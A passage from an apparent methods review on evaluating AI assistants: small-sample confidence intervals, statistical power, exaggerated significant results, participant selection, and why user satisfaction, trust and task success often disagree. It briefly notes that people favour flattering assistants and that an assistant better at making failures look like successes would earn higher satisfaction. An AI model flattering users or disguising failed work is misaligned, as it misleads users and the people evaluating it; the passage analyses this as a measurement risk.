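The study's other main conclusion, that there is a gap between usability and trust, has a problem that adding more experts would not solve. Both scores run from 0 to 100, but they have no common unit, because each is a share of the points available on its own set of statements, and some statements are easier to agree with than others. People will agree that a chatbot is friendly more readily than they will agree that it is safe to rely on. If we leave out the statement about relying on KICoPro to be correct, the trust score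 rises from 48.8 to 52.9, and the supposed gap shrinks by four points even though the experts' answers are the same. If the experts also rated a second diagram tool on both questionnaires, Lauer and colleagues could find out whether KICoPro did worse than the other tool on trust but not on usability.

### Estimating a success rate

In Frederiksen's repair study, *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI*, an AI agent asked each of 20 people whether the sticker on a wooden box was blue or green, then told them which of the box's ten numbered wires to connect. Nineteen of them finished the task.

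Textbooks usually give the interval for a rate q as q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). For 19 successes out of 20, this gives 85% to 105%, but a success rate can't be above 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that 20 successes are enough to rule out any future failure.

Sauro and Lewis (2005), in *Estimating Completion Rates from Small Samples Using Binomial Confidence Intervals*, tested how often the textbook confidence interval contains the true success rate. They repeatedly drew small samples from the results of nine tasks, each attempted by at least 49 people. For a task with a true success rate of 97.8%, the interval from five users contained that rate only 10% of the time, instead of 95%. In most of these samples all five users had succeeded, so the interval contained only the value 100%.

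The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably unsurprising. With z = 1.96, it is

[q + z²/2n ± z √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 19 successes out of 20, this gives 0.877 ± 0.114, or 76% to 99%. If the true rate were only 76%, at least 19 of 20 people would still succeed about 3% of the time. As a shortcut, Sauro and Lewis recommend adding two successes and two failures and then using the textbook formula, which gives nearly the same interval.

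| Successes | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93% to 96% |

The same problem affects tests of a model that involve no users. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that even with 100 questions, textbook 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

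The measured success rate was 95%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. For a repair assistant, that range runs from about one failure in four to one in a hundred. Frederiksen calls the result evidence of feasibility, which is fair, but the abstract's conclusion that the agent "remained robust throughout the interaction" is too strong for a study of 20 people.

Frederiksen also compares the result with an earlier online study in which all 70 participants completed a virtual version of the task. The comparison is weak evidence that real wires are harder, because only one of the 90 people in the two studies failed. If everyone was equally likely to be that person, there was a 22% chance that it would be one of the 20 who used real wires.

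The evidence that the two groups felt differently is better. The people with real wires rated the agent's trustworthiness and competence at 4.87 out of 7, compared with 5.74 for the people online, and chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. Frederiksen suggests that handling real electrical parts made people more cautious. But he didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, so the groups may have differed from the start.

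Intervals for proportions can also be used for opinions. All five of Lauer's experts disagreed that they could rely on KICoPro to be correct, and the interval for 5 of 5 starts at 57%. If the five are typical and formed their opinions independently, most experts like them would probably disagree too. The group discussion before the questionnaire makes this less certain, but the finding is still firmer than the overall trust score.

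### Missing a real difference

Researchers usually call a difference *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The *power* of a study is its chance of getting a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a simple formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

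n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference the study should be able to detect and σ² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For a success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose 55% of people complete a task with an old version of an assistant and 65% with a new one. The variance is about 0.24 and the difference is 0.10, so each group needs 16 × 0.24 / 0.01 = 384 people. The 16 is slightly rounded up, and a more precise calculation gives about 370. Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

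A 10-point improvement would matter to a company, but few studies of assistants are large enough to detect one reliably. Even Bean's medical trial, which split 1,298 people into four groups, had only about 325 in each. Many researchers aim for 30 people, but *Meaningful Associations Redux* points out that there is nothing special about that number. With 30 people in each group, a study has only a 48% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call medium.

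Detecting correlations also takes large groups. A study needs about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. With 20 people, only correlations above about 0.44 or below about −0.44 are statistically significant.

Frederiksen found a correlation of −0.07 between 20 people's familiarity with AI and their trust in the repair agent, and concluded that the two were independent. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.38. People who knew more about AI could have trusted the agent much less, or somewhat more, and this study would probably not have detected it.

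Few researchers in the field check power in advance. *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers at CHI had used a power calculation. A small study that reports "no significant difference" between two assistants hasn't shown that they are equally good if its confidence interval includes differences large enough to matter.

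### Why significant results are often exaggerated

When the true effect is modest, a small study reaches significance only if luck makes the effect look larger than it is. A significant result is therefore not more impressive because it came from only a few people.

Suppose many research teams compare the two versions of the assistant with success rates of 55% and 65%. The true gain is always 10 points, but each team measures something different because it tests different people. The table shows what happens if teams publish only significant gains:

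| People per group | Chance of a significant result | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 37 points |
| 50 | 18% | 24 points |
| 100 | 31% | 18 points |
| 200 | 54% | 14 points |
| 370 | 80% | 11 points |

With 20 people per group, a gain has to be about 30 points or more to be significant. If the true gain is about 10 points and only significant gains are published, every published gain is at least about three times the true one, even if no team cheats or makes a mistake.

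The significant correlations in the hiring study of 20 professionals ranged in size from 0.45 to 0.73. With so few people, a correlation had to exceed 0.44 to be significant, so the true correlations may well be smaller.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) points out that a significant result can even have the wrong sign. If the true correlation is 0.2 and each study has 20 people, about 14% of studies would get a significant result, and in roughly one in fifty of those the correlation would be negative.

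Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounded buttons on a website increased clicks by 55% compared with square ones. The result was statistically significant, but it came from 919 visits. Visitors clicked in about 32 of the 445 visits with square buttons and 53 of the 474 with rounded ones. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. They calculate that if the true increase were 2%, a significant result from a test as small as the original would exaggerate it by a factor of about 28 on average.

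Published results are consistent with significant findings often exaggerating the true effect. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, collected 26,841 statistical results from psychology and neuroscience. The median effect was 0.93 standard deviations among significant results and 0.24 among nonsignificant ones. Exaggeration can't explain the whole difference, because some of these effects really are larger than others.

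An exaggerated effect in a small study can also lead researchers to recruit too few people for the next one. *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI* (2026), which compared four ways of helping students with programming tasks, used the effect from its pilot studies to calculate that it needed 27 participants. That effect was very large, and if the true effect were half that size, the study would have needed about four times as many participants. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter to users, and to use the pilot to check whether the instructions make sense.

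### Who the few are

All these calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the people the researchers want to know about, which they almost never are. Lauer's experts worked for one organisation, and Frederiksen recruited his participants, all aged 18 to 44, from a university. Even if 95% of university members can follow spoken instructions and attach crocodile clips, the rate among 80-year-olds with stiff fingers may be much lower. Testing 2,000 more university members would narrow the interval around 95% but wouldn't help researchers estimate the rate for the 80-year-olds.

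A group of similar users can also hide a relationship. If everyone at the university already knew a lot about AI, differences in familiarity would be small and could explain little of the variation in trust. In a group that included people who had never used a chatbot, familiarity might have correlated clearly with trust.

Larger studies can be just as narrow. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed 526 people at one university about the university's own chatbot and ChatGPT. The researchers advertised the survey on the chatbot's start page, among other places, but people who had tried the chatbot, disliked it and never gone back would not have seen that advertisement. The field as a whole has the same problem. Linxen (2021) reports that 73% of the findings in CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 came from Western participants, who represent less than 12% of the world's population.

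A study needs people from different user groups, not just more people. A few people from each group may be enough to find faults, but estimating rates requires enough people in each group to calculate its own confidence interval. An overall success rate of 80% among 50 people could mean that all 40 office workers succeeded and all 10 warehouse workers failed.

Sometimes we know which way the selection is biased, and can still draw a conclusion in one direction. Lauer's testers had all used chatbots before, but didn't know how to word their requests to KICoPro. People who have never used a chatbot will probably find this at least as hard. If the testers had found it easy, we couldn't have concluded that beginners would too.

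### When a small study is the right choice

Small studies are sometimes the only option. If an organisation has only twelve people who draw its process diagrams and wants to know what those twelve think, a sample of five is a large share of the group. When n people are sampled from a group of N, the width of the interval is multiplied by √(1 − n/N). For five out of twelve, the uncertainty in the usability score would fall from 8.8 points to 6.7. If all twelve answered, there would be no sampling error, though their answers wouldn't represent another company's staff.

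A few experts can also notice problems that hundreds of other users would miss. Lauer and colleagues chose experts because they can spot subtle errors in a diagram. Their testers reported that KICoPro didn't follow company rules for naming steps, and that it gave no warning when they asked for symbols it couldn't draw. Researchers can't ask about such problems in a questionnaire until somebody has discovered them. One clear case is enough to show that a problem exists, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing whether it affects 10% of users or 40%.

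Researchers can also get more information from each person by having everyone try both assistants. Some people rate everything higher than others do, and comparing each person's two ratings cancels out this difference. For *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), in which each participant used two chatbots, the researchers calculated that they needed 24 people to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Using a separate group for each chatbot would require about 90 people in total, if people's ratings of the two chatbots have a correlation of 0.5. However, people may do better with the second chatbot because of what they learned from the first, so half of them should use the chatbots in the opposite order.

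Repeated ratings can make a study look larger than it is. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people each gave 620 ratings, covering ten models' answers to 62 questions, which makes 29,140 ratings. But 620 ratings from one person are not worth as much as one rating from each of 620 people. If a share ρ of the variation in ratings comes from differences between people, and k people give m ratings each, then for estimating an average rating the data are worth about

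km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ratings. If ρ is 0.1, the 29,140 ratings are worth about 463. Comparing the models with one another is easier, because a harsh judge is harsh to all ten. But the researchers recruited these 47 people through professional networks, and 36 of them used language models at least 40 times a week. However many answers they rate, they can't show which model a newcomer would prefer.

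## How far trust, satisfaction and task success agree

If satisfied users were nearly always the ones whose tasks had succeeded, testers could ask people how satisfied they were instead of checking their work, which takes more effort. Researchers have debated how closely satisfaction matches task success since the early 1990s, at first for ordinary software.

### The dispute over ordinary software

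In *Measuring usability* (1994), Nielsen and Levy compared users' preferences with their performance in 57 published studies. In about three quarters of cases, users preferred the design they had performed better with. If preference and performance were unrelated, this would happen about half the time when people compare two designs. Many of the papers reported too few statistics for Nielsen and Levy to determine more than which design scored better on each measure.

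Ratings and performance still disagreed in a quarter of the cases, which is a lot. In *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, Kissel (1995) had twelve people look up account numbers with three interfaces. All twelve rated typed commands lowest and also performed worst with them. But five rated a scrolling list best, although menus were faster. People's experience with software predicted whether their ratings matched their performance, though with only twelve people this could easily be chance. Kissel suggested using experienced evaluators when a team can collect only ratings.

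Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) argued against assuming that effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction agree in general. They had 87 people solve 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming problems, and found almost no correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were. They recommended measuring all three separately, and suspected that the three diverge more as tasks become more complex. A sample of 87 people is too small to detect a weak correlation reliably, because a correlation must exceed about 0.21 to be significant in a group of that size.

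For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007), Hornbæk and Law requested the raw data behind 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation between the two was 0.16. The correlation was positive in 86% of these studies, which suggests a weak link. For example, people's error rates were about 13% with the interfaces they preferred and 18% with the others.

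Two years later, Sauro and Lewis reported much stronger links in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009). They collected data from 90 usability tests with 2,286 users in total. Companies had run most of these tests on their own products. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.51 with task completion when testers asked about it after each task, and 0.24 when they asked once at the end of the session.

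It helps to put these results on a common footing. Take two users at random. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance that the more successful user is also the more satisfied one is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Source | Result | Chance that success and satisfaction point the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Levy | direction only | about 75% (for designs) |
| Hornbæk and Law | r = 0.16 | 55% (for users) |
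| Sauro and Lewis, asked after each task | r = 0.51 | 67% (for users) |
| Sauro and Lewis, asked at the end | r = 0.24 | 58% (for users) |

Even the strongest of these correlations puts one pair of users in three in the wrong order.

### What explains the different results

The gap between 0.16 and 0.51 comes partly from the kinds of task. Most tasks in the company tests had a definite end, such as submitting an expense report or putting paper in a printer. Hornbæk and Law's collection also included writing essays, drafting privacy rules and editing code.

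Hornbæk and Law sorted studies by task complexity and found that it had no effect on the correlations, contrary to what Frøkjær's team had suspected. The correlations did vary with how researchers measured success. Mistakes made along the way, such as opening the wrong menu, had a correlation of 0.44 with time taken, compared with 0.16 for mistakes in the finished work, such as a new bug in a program. Someone who opens the wrong menu loses time and notices, but someone who introduces a bug may finish early and be pleased with the result. Sauro and Lewis likewise point out that people may be unaware of errors in the outcome, in which case those errors can't affect their satisfaction.

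The level of averaging matters too. Sauro and Lewis calculated the correlation between task completion and satisfaction after each task in seven ways, including these four:

| What the correlation compares | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different people on the same task | 0.42 |
| Different tasks done by the same person | 0.63 |
| Tasks, each averaged over all the people | 0.68 |
| People, each averaged over all their tasks | 0.42 |

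Satisfaction was therefore a better guide to which tasks went wrong than to which people did badly. This makes sense because some people rate everything highly, which distorts comparisons between people but not between tasks.

The 0.51 is an average of all seven calculations. A rating at the end of a session gives only one number per person, so the 0.24 is better compared with the 0.42 in the last row. Those two figures still come from partly different tests. Among 325 people who gave both kinds of rating, the correlation with task completion was 0.43 for the ratings after each task and 0.35 for the one at the end. The timing of the question therefore probably matters, but much less than the difference between 0.51 and 0.24 suggests.

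Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ for Concurrent versus Retrospective*, ratings, give an example of what a later question can miss. People looked up answers online and on paper. They rated their confidence in each answer as they went, and rated each method's speed afterwards:

| | Online with links | Online with keyword search | Paper with cross-references | Paper with an index |
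|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time in seconds | 83 | 107 | 121 | 105 |
| Confidence in answers, rated during the tasks | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Speed, rated afterwards | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

During the tasks, people were least confident with the slowest method. Afterwards, they rated the paper index worst for speed, although it had taken no longer than keyword search. They may have been rating paper in general. The later ratings agreed better with the designer's predictions than with the measured times, so a team with only those ratings could have concluded that its designer was right. However, comparing the two ratings doesn't isolate the effect of when people were asked, because the questions were also different.

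Researchers still disagree about whether usability is one thing. Tractinsky (2018) called it a possible dead end, a loose label for several things that researchers should study separately. Usability may be made up of distinct parts, as a person's wealth is made up of a house, savings and a pension. Such parts need not rise and fall together, so low correlations among them would not be surprising. But if the measures are all signs of one underlying quality, as a high temperature and shivering are signs of a fever, they should correlate.

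Lewis defends this second view in *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* He argues that users who failed but gave high ratings seem more common than they are because such cases are easy to remember. He also cites the 325 people, whose results all correlated in the expected directions. But completion, time and errors formed one group and the satisfaction ratings formed another, so both sides can find support in those results.

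Lewis assumes that people using a well-designed system will complete their tasks quickly and be "sufficiently aware of this" to be satisfied. That is reasonable for a printer, since anyone can see whether the page came out, but much less safe for an assistant that summarises a contract, because users may not be able to tell whether the summary is accurate.

### How unreliable measures shrink a correlation

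Part of the disagreement between satisfaction and success may come from the measuring. The reliability of a score can be expressed as the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not random error. A correlation divides how far two measures vary together by how much each varies on its own. Random error makes each measure vary more without making them vary together, so the correlation shrinks:

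observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose success and satisfaction have a true correlation of 0.5, but their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.22. A researcher might report a weak link when the true link is moderate and the measures are unreliable.

Task success is often the weaker of the two measures. A questionnaire has many items, but a person may attempt only one or two tasks, and one success depends partly on luck. Suppose that across people, success on any task has a correlation of 0.15 with success on any other, and that satisfaction has a reliability of 0.8. If the true correlation is again 0.5, the number of tasks makes a large difference:

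| Tasks per person | Reliability of the success count | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Unreliable measures probably explain some of the gap between Hornbæk and Law's correlation of 0.16 and the 0.5 of the company tests, but not all of it. In Hornbæk and Law's studies, home-made satisfaction questionnaires had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.74, and standard ones 0.81. With a reliability of 0.74 for satisfaction, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.16 only if the measures of effectiveness had a reliability of about 0.15. That is believable when each person does one task, but not for most of these studies, many of which gave people dozens of tasks.

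The correlation between satisfaction and task success also shrinks when nearly everyone succeeds. If 95% of people complete a task and satisfaction ratings follow a bell curve, the correlation can't exceed 0.47, even if everyone who failed is less satisfied than everyone who succeeded. If everyone completes it, the correlation is undefined. A test of easy tasks therefore can't show that satisfaction is unrelated to success.

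Errors that two measures share, such as a good mood that raises every rating, make the measures agree more closely. This is one reason why two questionnaires from the same session usually agree better with each other than either does with a count of correct answers.

### Trust and preference when the AI is wrong

A person's attitude towards an AI assistant can change the result of a task, because it affects whether they accept a wrong answer.

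Two experiments from before the era of chatbots show how this works. Both used a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, the task was to judge from a photograph whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. The AI gave its answer with one of two explanations, either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of meals it considered similar. Sixty-five people used both versions:

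| | List of ingredients | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the version with which they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the one they preferred was not clearly worse overall. If the three-point advantage in the third row is real, the list of ingredients would even be the better choice for an AI that is wrong less than one time in six. Preferences also depended on the task. When 183 other people had to predict the AI's decisions instead of making their own, most preferred the photographs.

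Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before accepting an answer. One design asked for the person's own decision first, one showed the AI's answer only on request, and one imposed a 30-second wait. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Here is how often they picked the right ingredient:

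| | No AI | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with a design that prompts thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, people who trusted it more and people who liked it more did significantly worse. People who found the task harder were better at finding the right ingredient on those questions, perhaps because they did more of the thinking themselves.

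According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The averages fit that claim, with trust at 3.72 out of 5 for the designs that prompt thinking and 3.91 for ordinary explanations, but the differences in trust and preference were not significant. Only the complexity ratings differed significantly. The correlations within the group are better evidence of a conflict between liking the AI and catching its errors.

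A little arithmetic shows when trust should help. Suppose a person follows the assistant on a share f of tasks, without being able to tell when it is right. If the assistant is right at a rate a and the person alone would be right at a rate h, the person's expected success rate is

f × a + (1 − f) × h

Following the assistant more often raises success if the assistant's accuracy (a) is higher than the person's accuracy working alone (h), and lowers it if a is lower. The simulated AI was right on 75% of questions, and people working alone were right on 42%. At those rates, someone who follows the AI 90% of the time would be right on 72% of all questions, and someone who follows it half the time would be right on 59%. On the questions that the AI gets wrong, a is zero, so more trust always means less success.

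The negative correlation on those questions is therefore close to inevitable, and it doesn't show that trust is bad for people's work in general. A company could just as easily find that trust and success rise together by testing its assistant only on questions it answers correctly. But the formula doesn't explain why people who liked the AI more were also slightly worse at finding the right ingredient when the AI was right. They may have paid less attention.

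The formula also implies that trust and success can be unrelated when the assistant and the person are about equally good. In the hiring study of 20 professionals, for example, trust in AI predicted their satisfaction but not the quality of their notebooks.

### Satisfying conversations that failed

*GAUGE*, published in September 2026 by three researchers at Amazon, compared ratings of AI customer-service agents with what the agents had achieved. Another language model played the customers, who wanted things such as an exchange or a flight change. After each conversation, a mostly automatic check determined whether the agent had made the right changes in the shop's or airline's records.

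Three people then rated 150 transcripts without knowing the outcomes. They gave 40 of the conversations a satisfying rating, meaning at least 5 out of 7, and 23 of those had failed. The published percentages imply this table:

| Rating | Succeeded | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

Across all 150 conversations, failures were just as common among those people disliked as among those they rated highly, so a high rating did not indicate whether a conversation had failed. The 57.5% is misleading by itself because it makes highly rated conversations seem more likely to fail.

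With only 40 satisfying conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from 42% to 71%. The correlation across all 150 transcripts is stronger evidence. It was −0.15, with an interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so even Hornbæk and Law's modest 0.16 is hard to reconcile with this sample. The three raters agreed closely with one another, so unreliable ratings can't explain the result. Ratings for clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return didn't track success either, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.09. The five ratings correlated so strongly with each other that they seem to reflect a single general impression.

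The raters read transcripts of conversations with simulated customers, and had no stake in the outcome. A real customer might be more annoyed by a slow agent, or know something about her order that makes a false statement obvious. The study shows that observers couldn't tell success from failure by how satisfying a conversation seemed, but real users might be able to.

The agreement between ratings and task success also depends on which agents are tested. The transcripts came from twelve versions of one agent, four of which the researchers had deliberately impaired. One of these four had to stop after six steps and failed every task, yet its average rating was 4.64, higher than that of seven of the eight working versions. Each of its replies read as helpful until the conversation broke off. The other three impaired versions averaged between 2.7 and 3.1, below every working version, so the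 raters did notice that something was wrong with them.

Across the twelve versions, average ratings and success rates have a correlation of about 0.5. Twelve points are too few to be confident in that figure, but it fits the older finding that averages agree better than individual cases. Company rules may partly explain why ratings and success agree less within a single version. If a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, an agent that grants it will seem pleasant but fail the task.

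The researchers also used language models to judge about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, of which 40.2% had failed. They gave one judge the agent's actions and the customer's goal, and required it to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. Only 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed. They gave another judge only the conversation and had it rate how the conversation would feel to the customer. Of the conversations it rated as satisfying, 32.7% had failed, not much below the 40.2% for all conversations.

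Even the judge that rated only feelings usually ranked two agents correctly when their success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. It gave the worse agent the higher average rating in about 10% of these pairs, compared with 30% of pairs with closer rates. The judge that considered the outcome got only about 1% of the very different pairs in the wrong order, but did no better on the close ones (31%). Similarly, all twelve of Kissel's participants gave the worst interface the lowest rating, but they were divided over the other two.

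### When to expect disagreement

Satisfaction and success should disagree most when users can't see the errors. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 70% of tasks. Of the users who notice no failure, 85% are satisfied, and of those who notice one, 30% are. The only thing that changes from row to row is how many failures users notice:

| Share of failures that users notice | Satisfaction rate | Share of satisfied users whose task failed | Correlation between satisfaction and success |
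|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69% | 13% | 0.54 |
| Half | 77% | 22% | 0.30 |
| A fifth | 82% | 27% | 0.13 |
| None | 85% | 30% | 0 |

These invented figures cover about the same range as the correlations in the older studies, although the users' standards are the same in every row. In the last row, tasks fail as often for satisfied users as for all users, as they did in *GAUGE*. The satisfaction rate rises from 69% to 85% even though the work doesn't improve. An assistant that got better at making its failures look like successes would therefore have a higher satisfaction rate.

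Users can often tell when ordinary software has failed, but they can miss a failure in a fluent summary. We should therefore expect trust, satisfaction and task success to agree less for summaries, advice and research than for tasks such as booking a restaurant, where the restaurant either has the reservation or doesn't. The same assistant can belong in the first row of the table for one task and near the bottom for another.

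How closely ratings match the quality of the assistant's work also depends on who the user is. A lawyer may notice that a contract summary leaves out a clause when her client would not, so lawyers' ratings should track the quality of summaries better than clients' ratings. But a lawyer who uses the assistant to avoid reading the contract may notice no more than the client.

The measures are also likely to disagree when users want something other than a correct result. People rate flattery favourably even when it misleads them. The developers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down may have valued the easier work. Designs that reduce errors by making people think can get lower satisfaction ratings because they make the work harder.

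User preference is also a less reliable guide to task success when two versions perform similarly. If one assistant completes 80% of tasks and another 40%, users will probably prefer the better one, even if many individual ratings are wrong. If the rates are 80% and 77%, their preference could easily depend on a slightly friendlier tone. Companies usually face close choices like this, because they seldom need a survey to reject an assistant that completes half as many tasks.

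The best time to ask users for ratings depends on when they can see an error. When software is hard to use, the older studies support asking straight after the task, while users remember the difficulty. That may be too early if an assistant says it has arranged a refund, because the customer can't yet tell whether the money will arrive. A week later she will know, though she may have forgotten how long the conversation took.

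## Combining the three measures in one evaluation

An evaluator who measures satisfaction, trust and task success needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. She can average them, use success to predict satisfaction, require a minimum on each, or report them side by side. The rule matters most when people like an assistant that is often wrong, or dislike one that is usually right. Here are two invented assistants of these kinds, with each score out of 100:

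| | Liked but often wrong | Usually right but disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 55 | 90 |
| Speed | 90 | 55 |
| Satisfaction | 90 | 50 |

### Averaging the measures

*A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics Into a Single Score* (Sauro and Kindlund, 2005) combines completion, errors, time and satisfaction into one number because managers find several usability measures on different scales hard to take in. To make such a composite score, an evaluator has to put the measures on a common scale and decide how much weight to give each.

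Sauro, in *10 Things to Know about the Single Usability Metric (SUM)*, gives an example that turns every measure into a percentage:

| Measure | Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 80% of attempts | none | 80% |
| Errors | 20 errors by 10 people with 5 chances each | 1 − 20/50 | 60% |
| Satisfaction | mean 5.6 of 7, standard deviation 2, target 5 | (5.6 − 5)/2 = 0.3 | 61.7% |
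| Time | mean 50 seconds, standard deviation 40, target 80 | (80 − 50)/40 = 0.75 | 77.3% |

For satisfaction and time, we calculate the distance from the target in standard deviations. We then use a bell curve to convert that distance into the share of ratings or times we would expect to be better than the target. The average of the four scores is 69.75%.

The result depends on the choice of targets. Sauro's example uses a satisfaction target of 5 out of 7, but Sauro and Kindlund had suggested 5.6. With a target of 5.6, the same users' satisfaction score would be 50% and the composite 66.8%.

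Sauro and Kindlund analyzed 1,860 task attempts by 129 people using financial and accounting software. They used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation in the data. The best weights were nearly equal, so they gave the four measures equal weight. The resulting sum captured 53% to 60% of the variation, and the rest is lost in the composite. For example, some users finished a task successfully, quickly and happily but made errors along the way, which only the error count showed.

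This analysis finds the weights that best summarise the data, but it can't show how much a wrong answer matters. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to the indexes that rank countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them.

With equal weights, the liked assistant scores 78 and the accurate one 65. The accurate assistant scores higher only if task success gets more than about 52% of the total weight. The OECD notes that adding scores lets a surplus on one measure make up for a deficit on another, and suggests multiplying them instead to limit this. Multiplying hardly helps here, because the cube root of the product is 76 for the liked assistant and 63 for the accurate one.

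Adding trust would make the composite worse. If the liked assistant scored 85 for trust and the accurate one 45, their composites would be 80 and 60. People who like an assistant often trust it too, so the composite would partly count the same good impression twice. It would also rise with trust even when the assistant doesn't deserve it.

### Predicting satisfaction from success and cost

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, let users' ratings set the weights. Their framework is for computer systems that people talk to, and it models satisfaction as a result of how well the task went and what the conversation cost the user:

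Performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ is task success and each c is a quantity to be minimized, such as the number of turns or corrections. N puts the measures on a common scale by subtracting each measure's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The evaluator collects satisfaction ratings for a set of conversations and uses regression to find the weights α and w that best predict them. She can then estimate satisfaction from the records of new conversations without collecting more ratings.

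Success is the share of details the system got right, corrected for guessing. If p is the uncorrected share and g is the share expected by chance, then κ = (p − g)/(1 − g). A system with 79.5% of details right, when chance would give 7.9%, has a κ of 0.78.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up data on two train-timetable systems, each with eight users. One asks callers to confirm every detail, and the other moves on unless they object:

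| | Confirms every detail | Moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Users with every detail right | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average number of turns spent on corrections | 27 | 10 |
| Average satisfaction (ratings from 1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The fitted weights are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for corrections, so the system that got fewer conversations right has the better score. The difference is not statistically significant, but the example shows that "performance" in PARADISE means predicted satisfaction, so an accurate system that people dislike will normally score badly.

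An assistant that is liked but wrong can do even better under PARADISE. In the made-up data, everyone whose conversation failed gave a rating of 1 or 2. But if users can't tell when an answer is wrong, wrong answers won't lower their ratings, and the regression will give success a weight near zero. A fast assistant with fluent wrong answers would then get an excellent score.

If the weight on task success is near zero even though success varied a lot, users probably either didn't notice the failures or didn't mind them. The weights on the costs can also help a team learn why people dislike an accurate assistant.

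The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as still widely used as a baseline. However, PARADISE's weights may not carry over from one system to another, as Walker and colleagues themselves warned. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when models fitted to one system were applied to other systems, they predicted satisfaction much better for some than for others.

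Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), applied the method to two versions of a spoken weather service, with 76 and 68 users. In the first version, a person secretly chose the replies, and satisfaction depended mostly on how often callers heard that there was no data. In the second, software chose the replies, and satisfaction depended on time taken, task success and how often the system checked details. The models of satisfaction for the two versions had no predictor in common. They explained only 44% and 18% of the variation in satisfaction at first, and 58% and 26% after the researchers removed outlying cases.

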